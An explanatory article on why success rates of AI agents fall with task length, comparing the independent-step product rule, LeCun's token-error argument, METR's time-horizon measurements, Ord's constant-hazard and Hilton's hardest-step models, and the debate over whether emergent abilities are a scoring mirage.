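# Correlated errors, uneven step difficulty and bottlenecks in multi-step AI tasks

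## What does the independent-step model assume?

A multi-step AI task is one that an AI system can finish only by getting several steps right in turn. To fix a bug, for instance, it has to read the code, find the fault, change the right lines and check that the change works. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser, now do many such tasks. Anyone who wants to use them needs to know how often they finish, and forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do depend on how that rate falls as tasks get longer.

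The independent-step model is the simplest account of a run's success rate, where a run is one attempt by one model at one task, from start to finish. It treats the task as a chain of steps, where a step is any part of the task that can succeed or fail. The run's success rate is then the product of the steps' separate success rates (the product rule). If all n steps are alike and each succeeds with probability p, the run succeeds with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. To finish the 100-step task half the time, it would need to get 99.3% of steps right.

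When a task requires every step to succeed, its success rate is always the chance of passing the first step, times the chance of passing the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. The independent-step model replaces each conditional probability with that step's overall success rate, and usually assumes the same rate, p, for every step. Real tasks differ from the model in these two respects.

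### LeCun's argument about tokens

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the rule to argue against autoregressive language models. These models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, conditioning each on the tokens before it. In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun let e be the probability that any generated token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, and gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ. He wrote that training can make e smaller, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely", and he proposed building models that are not autoregressive. PPC Land reported that he still called autoregressive models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

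Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, uses the independent-step formula to calculate that with an error rate e of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct output halves about every 70 tokens, and with 0.1% about every 700. Agents in 2026 finish software jobs that involve far more text than that, so either e is very small or the formula does not describe them. A single success rate cannot show which is true, because some value of e will always reproduce it. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time in runs of a million tokens fits the formula if e is about seven in ten million. To test the formula, we need to check whether the same e also fits runs half as long and twice as long.

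LeCun's image of a tree also depends on what counts as an error. The tree contains every partial answer that could still be completed correctly, so leaving it is irreversible by definition. Suppose a model writes a wrong line in a proof, notices, and retracts it. If the finished proof counts as correct, the answer never left the tree, and e covers only errors that no continuation can fix. These may be much rarer than errors in general and need not be equally likely at every token. If the proof counts as incorrect despite the retraction, e is easy to measure, but the standard of correctness is stricter than most users need.

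*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded to the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence between token errors is a strong assumption. Fridman then asked whether training might pull a model's text back towards the truth. Miranda makes that idea testable with a two-state process, in which a model that has gone off track has some chance of getting back on track at every step. If such a process fits success rates better than (1 − e)ⁿ does, the argument's algebra is still valid, but it doesn't accurately describe the systems people run.

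### How METR measures a time horizon

The other prominent use of the product rule concerns agents, and it relies on measurements by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one-second choices to 30-hour projects. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or a researcher's estimate where there were none. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored automatically as a success or a failure.

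For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in statistics, to these outcomes:

success probability = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and β and h are fitted parameters, with β setting how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and an agent may need far less time than h to do them. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

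METR's estimates are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and its estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that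 the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months.

### Ord's constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used survival analysis to explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task may be unable to do a 16-hour one, even though the longer task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step, or in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a human.

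The shape of the curve follows in a few lines. Let S(t) be the chance of getting through a task of length t. If the chance of surviving the next stretch of work depends only on how long that stretch is, then a task of length s + t is a task of length s followed by one of length t, and

S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t)

The only curves that start at 1, fall steadily and obey this equation for all lengths are exponentials, S(t) = exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. Radioactive decay follows the same law, and as with an isotope one can describe an agent by its half-life T, the length at which S is one half. T equals ln 2 / λ, and it is the same thing as the 50% time horizon. In terms of T the curve reads

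S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

At t = 2T, the predicted probability of success is 25%. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. More generally, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and an agent completes a task half as long as the horizon about 71% of the time.

The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent Ord had data for, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord judged this ratio of about a quarter close enough to 0.32, given the noise. Across models, though, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while a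 constant hazard would make it only about three times shorter. This difference suggests that the success rate falls more gently with task length than an exponential curve does.

Ord compared his curve with METR's by eye and called the evidence merely suggestive. He preferred the exponential because it fitted about as well with one free parameter where the logistic has two. From the fit he drew a tentative inference about mechanism: long tasks consist of many subtasks, failure at any one of them sinks the whole, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also saw what might undo it. The people in METR's study succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would leave them at about 6% at 12 hours, and they were still above 20%. Perhaps people repair their mistakes better. Or perhaps the graph pools people of different skill, since a mixture of exponentials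 falls more slowly than a single exponential does, and Ord noted that pooling easy and hard tasks would do the same to an agent's curve. (He has since accepted that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on.)

### Success against length and success against ability

The product rule can be plotted as a length curve, which shows how a single model's chance of success changes with task length, or as an ability curve, which shows how the chance of success on a single task changes with model ability. The table gives the rule's figures for both, using the error rate per step as a proxy for ability.

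| Steps in task | 4% error per step | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 13% | 36% | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 13% | 37% | 61% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 13% | 37% |

Each column is a length curve, which falls fastest at the start and then flattens towards zero. Each row is an ability curve. For a long task, it stays near zero at first as models improve, then climbs quickly and levels off near 100%. In Ord's terms, an agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds at a four-hour task 6% of the time. This rises to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% as the half-life doubles four times, to 16 hours. Those four doublings take 28 months if the half-life doubles every seven months, and a little over 14 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

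The same numbers recur along the table's diagonals because, under the product rule, success depends almost entirely on the number of steps multiplied by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore helps about as much as halving the number of steps. The curve for task length can be used to predict the curve for model ability only while the rule's assumptions hold. If a task contains one step that the model nearly always fails, for example, adding twenty easy steps hardly changes the success rate, but switching to a better model that can do the hard step can raise it substantially.

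The horizons at different success rates can grow at the same rate even if the hazard rate isn't constant. If a better model cuts the hazard rate by some factor at every point of a task, its curve of success rate against task length stretches along the length axis by that factor, whatever the curve's shape. Ord points out that only such a uniform cut makes the horizons at all success rates grow at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, so progress looked like a uniform cut in the hazard rate, at least over the period they studied.

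### The assumptions

The model needs five things to be true.

1. Equal steps: every step, or every minute of human work, carries the same risk. Moving house is not like this, since fifty boxes go down the stairs without trouble and then comes the piano. Nor are METR's tasks alike at a given length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third, METR reports. If each of those tasks were a coin toss, six runs at a task would all come out the same way about once in 32 tasks.

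2. Independent errors: a failure at one step carries no information about the others. A baker who misreads the oven dial in the morning spoils every tray that day. The worry extends to whole tasks, because METR's 228 fall into 79 families of related ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the independence behind the standard logistic fit "certainly wrong", though they add that the fitted curves may be right all the same.

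3. A hazard that does not depend on history: the risk is the same in the first minute and the five-hundredth, and the same after a clumsy start as after a clean one. A driver who misses a turning, gets flustered and misses the next one too is a counterexample. Ord remarked that such a lack of memory would be a surprising property in an agent that reasons.

4. No recovery: an error, once made, sinks the run. Anyone who has used a backspace key knows otherwise. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs, 12 of 31 by an early GPT-4 model consisted of repeating actions that had already failed, against 2 of 32 by the later o1. The sample contains only failures, and o1's came on harder tasks, so it cannot give either model's rate of recovery, but it does suggest that the ability to recover changes from one model to the next.

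5. Every step necessary: the task succeeds only if all its parts do. A cook who forgets the parsley still serves dinner. Seven of METR's original tasks, all in machine-learning research, have a continuous score and a pass mark equal to the average that people reached in about eight hours, so an agent can bungle one idea and make up the points with another.

If p is the rate of getting a step right the first time, recovery from errors and nonessential steps can only raise the success rate above the product rule's figure. For uneven steps, shared causes and the effects of history, the direction of the error depends on how p was estimated and which of the two curves is being considered.

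### What counts as a step

LeCun counts each token as a step, and Ord in effect counts each minute of human work. Other studies count tool calls, conversation turns or subtasks. If all five assumptions hold, this choice does not change the predicted success rate. Twenty steps with a 95% chance of success each can also be treated as five blocks of four steps, with an 81% chance of success per block. The task succeeds 36% of the time either way. Ord made the same point about an hour-long task, which can be divided into six ten-minute pieces, or into one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces.

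When the assumptions fail, an analyst's findings depend on what counts as a step. Suppose an agent types a wrong command, reads the error message and types the right one. An analyst who counts commands will record one failure in two steps, followed by a recovery, while one who counts subtasks will record no failure. The same run can therefore suggest either frequent errors with frequent repair or rare errors with no repair. Anyone who uses the per-command error rate in the product rule will greatly underestimate the agent's chance of success.

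The human time for a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a code base's own maintainers to fix the same issues. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor is fairly harmless, because it rescales the half-life but leaves the curve exponential. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried.

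Minutes of human time are not equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks for 26 AI systems and compared it with the time humans took. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR also observes that agents take fewer actions than people do, often writing in one go code that a person would build up by trial. If the number of steps an agent faces grew only as the square root of human time, a task four times as long as the agent's 50% horizon would have twice as many steps, and the agent would succeed 25% of the time, where Ord's formula gives 6%. The hazard rate per minute would then fall as tasks got longer, even though the risk at each step stayed the same.

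METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only in light of what one has already tried. Getting all thousand mathematics problems right comes closest to the separate steps that the product rule assumes. Debugging leaves far more room for shared causes, inherited errors and repairs, because each step depends on the ones before it.

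## What happens when some steps are much harder than others?

As long as errors are independent, the product rule holds even when some steps are much harder than others, so a task's success rate is still p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. But analysts usually know only the average of these rates, p̄, and calculate p̄ⁿ, which is too high whenever the rates differ.

### Unequal steps with the same average

The reason is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The geometric mean of several rates, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), is never larger than their ordinary average, and the two are equal only if all the rates are the same. Raising both to the power n gives

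p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ p̄ⁿ

Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a task success rate of 60%. If nine steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average is still 95%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. The gap can be much wider in longer tasks. If 99 steps never fail and one succeeds 10% of the time, the average is 99.1%. Applying the product rule to that average gives 40%, but the true rate is 10%.

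No other arrangement with the same average has a lower success rate than these. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, so a task's success rate is at least 1 − n(1 − p̄), and it equals that minimum when all the failure is in one step. If all we know is that ten steps average 95%, the task's success rate is between 50% and 60%. With twenty steps at the same average, the range is 0% to 36%, with 0% occurring when one step is impossible and the other nineteen are certain.

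Differences in difficulty between steps have little effect on a task's success rate if all the steps are fairly easy. Suppose fifty steps each have a 99.9% success rate and another fifty each have 98.1%, for an average of 99%. The harder steps fail 19 times as often, but the task still succeeds 36.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for a hundred steps at 99%. A task's success rate is exp(−H), where H is the sum of −ln p over its steps and p is each step's success rate. A step with error rate e adds e + e²/2 + e³/3 + … to H. When every e is small, the higher powers are negligible, so H depends almost entirely on the sum of the error rates. But a step with a 90% error rate adds 2.3 to H rather than 0.9.

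Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, measured the difficulty of each step in two puzzles, under conditions close to these assumptions. They gave each model the best strategy and asked for each move in a separate call, which contained the current position but none of the model's earlier moves or reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move, with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of n pieces on a single row have to change places, its error rate was near zero on most moves, but from n = 12 it was above 50% on a few. On the worst of these, o4-mini tended to lose count, writing down a board with one piece missing when a piece joined a long block of its own colour. GPT-5.2 also had hard moves at n = 15, mostly different from o4-mini's.

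In this setting o4-mini finished 14% of runs at n = 11, which takes 143 moves, and none of 50 runs at n = 12, which takes 168. If every move had been equally likely to succeed, 14% over 143 moves would have meant about 10% over 168. Pushkin and Abbé also had the model answer each move repeatedly and took the first answer to lead by three votes. This raised success to 76% at n = 11, but only to 16% at n = 12, and it did not help at n = 13. Voting corrects occasional errors on moves the model usually gets right. Where a wrong answer is the most common one, voting makes failure nearly certain, so success rates differ even more between steps than they did without it.

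The same kind of voting works very well when no step is that hard. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to complete a very long Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with typical error rates of around one in a thousand per move. But some moves had unusually high error rates, and the team discarded overlong answers largely to reduce these errors. They call them "correlated errors" because repeated answers to the same hard move tend to be wrong together, though errors at different moves can still be independent.

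### Difficulty that varies at random from step to step

The inequality applies to a single task, but METR's length curves pool many tasks. Ord considered the pooled case in a comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post by the AI researcher Jacob Hilton. Ord imagined a gauntlet of subtasks in which each success rate pᵢ is a random variable, and wrote that he was "not sure what distribution this creates".

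If each step's difficulty comes independently from the same distribution, the result is an exponential again. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

average success over tasks of n steps = E[p₁ × … × pₙ] = E[p₁] × … × E[pₙ] = μⁿ

where E stands for the average over tasks and μ is the mean success rate of a step. The spread of difficulty drops out completely. A pool of steps that includes a few terrible ones gives the same length curve as a pool in which every step succeeds at rate μ.

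This is consistent with the inequality, as an example shows. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of being certain and a 10% chance of being a coin toss, which makes μ 95%. Among ten-step tasks, 35% contain no coin toss and always succeed, 39% contain one and succeed half the time, and 26% contain two or more. The average success rate is 60%, the same as for ten steps at 95% each. If every task had exactly one coin toss, the average would be 50%, but here the tasks with none raise it.

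For long tasks, the average success rate is a poor estimate of a typical task's chance of success. At 100 steps, the average in this example is 0.6%, but a task with the usual ten coin tosses succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Most of the successes come from the small share of tasks with unusually few hard steps.

Success rates can fall exponentially with task length even if nothing in the agent's behaviour is random. Suppose 5% of steps are impossible for an agent and it never fails at the others. Repeated runs of the same task would always end the same way, but the success rate across all tasks of n steps would still be 0.95ⁿ. So a good exponential fit to METR's data would not show that an agent has a small risk of failing in every minute of work. The agent might instead meet impossible steps at a steady rate as tasks get longer.

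### Difficulty that a whole task shares

The pooled curve does bend if steps in the same task are equally difficult but tasks differ. If every step of a task succeeds at rate p, and p varies between tasks with mean μ, the pooled success rate for n steps is E[pⁿ]. This is at least μⁿ, and the ratio of the two grows with n. The table compares three ways of arranging the same steps, half of which succeed 99% of the time and half 91%.

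| Steps in task | Every task half easy, half hard | Each step easy or hard at random | Whole tasks easy or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.3% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| 50 | 7.4% | 7.7% | 30.7% |
| 100 | 0.54% | 0.59% | 18.3% |

At 100 steps, nearly all the successes in the last column come from the easy tasks, which succeed 37% of the time. Ord pointed out that the hazard rate could be constant within every task, even though it may appear to fall as a task goes on when the results are pooled. This effect requires the steps to share a difficulty across the whole task. If steps come in blocks of five, with a separate difficulty for each block, every block acts as one larger step and the curve is exponential in the number of blocks.

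METR's data show some sign that task length does not fully capture difficulty. The errors in METR's own logistic fit are similar within groups of models and within groups of tasks. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec instead wrote the probability of success as exp(−H), where H is again a sum over steps, and let the logarithm of H depend on the model, the task and the task's length. This removed the pattern among models, but errors were still similar within groups of tasks, and Ududec does not know why.

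### A few key tokens among many easy ones

Uneven difficulty is also the basis of a reply to LeCun's argument about tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of a text into two groups. The k key tokens are those whose correctness depends on distant context or on general knowledge, such as factual claims and logical operators. Grammar and the nearby text largely determine the rest. With a separate error rate for each group, the chance of a correct text is

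P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If e_non is negligible, only k matters, and the shape of the length curve depends on how k grows with n. Arbuzov and colleagues describe three regimes:

- k grows as the logarithm of n. Success then falls as a power of n, because (1 − e)^(a ln n) equals n^(a ln(1 − e)).
- k grows as the square root of n. Success falls as exp(−c√n), which is called a stretched exponential.
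- k stops growing at some maximum, and success stops falling.

The chance that a long text is correct depends heavily on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the text's length, n. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with a 2% error rate each, and the other tokens never fail. The text is correct 67% of the time. At 100,000 tokens, the chance is still 67% if k stays at 20, but it falls to 51% if k grows logarithmically and 1.8% if k grows with the square root of n. If k grew in proportion to n, the text would have 2,000 key tokens and practically no chance of being correct.

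The evidence Arbuzov and colleagues cite does not rule out this last case. They rely on a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays at 9% as texts get longer, k is proportional to n and success still falls exponentially, though more slowly than if every token were a key token. They describe the share as small and stable, which is hard to reconcile with a k that grows more slowly than n.

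The assumption about easy tokens is also stricter than it looks. An error rate of one in 100,000 on each of them would still put at least one error in 63% of texts of 100,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates, but it must fall quickly for the success rate to level off. If it fell in proportion to 1/position, for instance, the expected number of errors would grow without limit as texts got longer, and the success rate would keep falling.

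Arbuzov and colleagues call the framework "a synthesis, not a derivation". They have not measured k, e_key and e_non together on any one benchmark, or fitted the three regimes to data. In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues further split the key tokens into easy and hard ones, and attribute most failures to the hard ones. They do not measure what share of key tokens are hard, because existing catalogues of errors record the kind of error but not how many decisions were hard. They also concede that reliability remains difficult wherever the number of hard decisions grows with task length.

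Dependence on distant context is only an indirect measure of difficulty. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, searched for decisive tokens directly, in 1,610 answers that seven small open models gave to mathematics problems. They generated 64 continuations from each token to estimate the chance of a correct final answer, and marked every token at which this chance dropped by about 20 percentage points or more. They found 709 such tokens in 358 of the answers. They then took wrong answers and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first marked token. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations from just before the token were correct, compared with 23% of those from just after it.

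Single tokens can therefore matter a great deal, although 709 is probably an overcount. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of the marked tokens were ones it was more than 99% certain to write. Writing such a token can hardly change the true chance of success, because the chance just before it already takes the likely token into account, so these drops are presumably noise in the estimates. A real drop also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. About a third of the answers with a marked token still ended correctly, and the two-rate formula has no term for such recovery.

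### Hilton's hardest-step model

Hilton takes uneven difficulty to its limit, where the hardest step alone decides the outcome. A longer task has more steps, so it is also more likely to contain a very hard one. To turn this into a formula, take n random numbers for the task, which represent the difficulties of its steps, and m random numbers from the same distribution for the model. The model succeeds if its largest number exceeds the task's largest number. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the largest overall, and m of them belong to the model, so

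success probability = m / (m + n)

The distribution of the numbers doesn't matter. If n is proportional to the time t a person needs, the formula becomes h / (h + t), where h is the 50% horizon. This is METR's logistic curve with β fixed at 1 (using natural logarithms), so it has one free parameter, like Ord's exponential.

Hilton's curve falls more gently than Ord's, which assumes a constant hazard rate. At twice the 50% horizon, Hilton's curve gives a success rate of 33%, compared with 25% for Ord's. At four times the horizon, the rates are 20% and 6%. On tasks half as long as the horizon, Hilton's curve is slightly lower, at 67% compared with 71%. It puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

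The formula is a case of the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which each side has a strength and the odds of winning are the ratio of the two strengths. Hilton took the idea of drawing random numbers from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), a study of AI agents that play the board game Hex. Jones found that an agent with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number won.

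Hilton tested the prediction that β is 1 by rerunning METR's code for 14 AI models. The fitted values ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5, and 12 of the 14 were below 1. The value for METR's human participants was 0.56. An exponential curve has a slope of about 1.4 at its 50% point in the same units, so the AI models' values are closer to Hilton's prediction than to Ord's. Hilton suggests that the values tend to be below 1 because human times are a noisy measure of n, and this noise flattens a fitted curve. But it would also flatten an exponential curve, so we can't tell from this comparison which account is right.

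Later models fit the prediction less well. Hilton's model implies that the slope should be about the same for every AI model on a given set of tasks, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, estimated slopes from about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro on METR's enlarged suite. The estimates cover ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, and the three with the longest horizons have the three lowest slopes. However, Zhao gives no margins of error, and the slopes depend heavily on the suite. GPT-5's slope is 1.1 on METR's original tasks and 0.8 on the enlarged set.

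Hilton acknowledges that a model can fail at a step easier than the hardest one, which his formula does not allow. Ord objected that comparing the two largest numbers is an odd way to represent a task, and that the agent should have to face the steps one by one. But facing steps of independently varying difficulty one by one gives an exponential curve, so hard steps alone cannot produce Hilton's gentler one. His curve is gentler because the model's largest number stays the same for every step of a run and so acts as a shared cause. Zhao also proves that any curve of METR's form with β at or below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, if the rate differs between tasks.

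Hilton thinks the ideal model would let longer tasks have more steps and harder steps. That would need extra parameters, and he expected METR's data to be too noisy to estimate them in the near future. He therefore recommended keeping the two-parameter logistic curve for now.

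## Does a hard step make an ability appear suddenly as models improve?

A hard step does not by itself make success jump as models improve. If one step is much harder than the rest, the task's ability curve (its success rate plotted against model ability) nearly matches that step's curve, so the task's curve is steep only if models learn that step abruptly. Many equally hard steps mainly raise the ability a model needs to succeed, and they make the curve less than 40% steeper. Both results follow from the product rule, and they are relevant to a dispute about language models that began in 2022.

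### The mirage argument

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that people could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family was a prominent example.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. They supposed that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows. The loss here is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. With c and α as positive constants, a power law for the loss gives

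p = exp(−(N/c)^(−α))

For an answer of L tokens that must all be right, the product rule then gives

accuracy = p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^(−α))

When p, the chance of getting each token right, rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, accuracy on a whole five-token answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls more steadily, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose abruptly with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts, although the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that token errors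 aren't really independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks: exact string match, where the whole answer must be right, and multiple-choice grade, where the model scores 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability. The product rule can explain only the exact-match cases, because a multiple-choice answer is a single step. Its score jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than every wrong one.

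For the multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve without any learning. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an expected Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. The 2024 paper concludes, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities appear once the pre-training loss passes a tipping point, which remains even with continuous scores.

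*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions whether the number of wrong tokens measures skill at arithmetic. An answer that is off by 1 and one that is off by 8,000 may each have a single wrong digit. According to the survey, some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show jumps when the metric is changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

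### How steep can the curve be?

The mirage argument treats all tokens alike. To allow for unequal steps, let step i succeed with probability

pᵢ = σ(a(θ − bᵢ))

where θ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the step's difficulty, and a sets how steeply success rises with ability. σ is the S-shaped function in METR's formula, and for now a is the same for every step. As ability rises, ln pᵢ rises at the rate a(1 − pᵢ), so a step that the model already gets right contributes almost nothing. The logarithm of the task's success rate, P, is the sum of the steps' logarithms, which means that

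dP/dθ = P × a × Σ(1 − pᵢ)

When the task succeeds half the time, the slope is therefore 0.5a times the sum of the steps' failure rates.

At 50% success (P = 0.5), that sum lies between 0.5 and ln 2, or about 0.693. It is at least the chance that some step fails, which is 0.5, and it equals 0.5 when a single step causes all the failures. It can't exceed ln 2 because 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, and the values of −ln pᵢ add up to ln 2. Many equal steps bring the sum close to this limit. The slope at 50% success therefore ranges from 0.25a for a single bottleneck step to about 0.347a for many equal steps.

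| Equal steps | Step success when task success is 50% | Shift of the curve to the right | Slope at 50% | Step success as the task goes from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.250a | 10% to 90% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 0.9/a | 0.293a | 31.6% to 94.9% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 2.6/a | 0.335a | 79.4% to 99.0% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 5.0/a | 0.345a | 97.7% to 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 7.3/a | 0.346a | 99.77% to 99.99% |

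Going from one step to a hundred makes the curve 38% steeper, and nearly all of that increase comes from the first ten steps. The shift to the right keeps growing logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in steps adding about 2.3/a to the ability the task requires.

Making one step harder than the others undoes the small gain in steepness that comes from having many equal steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at the ability where the hardest succeeds half the time, the other 99 each fail about once in 3,000 tries. The slope at 50% is then 0.257a, barely above the 0.25a of a single step. If the hard step has a different steepness, a_hard, the slope is close to 0.25 × a_hard. This exceeds the slope for many equal steps only if a_hard is more than 1.39 times a.

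At the current pace of progress, a task takes more than a year to go from 10% to 90% success, whether it has many equal steps or a single bottleneck step. With many equal steps, the error rate per step must halve about four and a half times. This takes 16 months if error rates halve every 3.6 months, which is how fast METR's time horizons have lately doubled. With a single bottleneck step, the odds of failure must halve 6.3 times, which takes 23 months at the same pace.

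Schaeffer and colleagues' formula behaves the same way. Plotted against ln N, its curve has the same shape for every answer length, with a slope of 0.347α at 50%. A longer answer only shifts the curve to the right by (ln L)/α. This shift can still make an ability look sudden, because it puts smaller models on the curve's flat lower tail, where successes are too rare for a small test to detect.

### Plotting against per-step accuracy

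Success on the same task rises far more suddenly if the horizontal axis shows per-step accuracy, p, instead of ability. For n equal steps, task success, P, is pⁿ, and its slope against p at 50% success is about n/2. In a 100-step task near 50% success, each extra tenth of a percentage point in per-step accuracy therefore adds about five points to task success. As the last column of the table shows, going from 10% to 90% success takes an 80-point rise in per-step accuracy for a one-step task, but only about two points for a 100-step task.

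The difference comes from plotting against p. As p approaches 100%, equal gains in ability raise it less and less, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as large a gain in ability as going from 91% to 99%. A near-vertical line on this kind of chart can therefore occur even when progress over time is slow. Estimating how soon a task will become feasible requires replacing p with something that grows at a known pace, such as computing power or the calendar date.

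### Do single skills switch on abruptly?

Since the product rule adds so little steepness, a truly sudden ability must contain at least one step that models learn suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns all its skills suddenly. In their account, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the share of cases that need the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then the loss of a model with n skills exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−α). The total loss then follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each skill suddenly.

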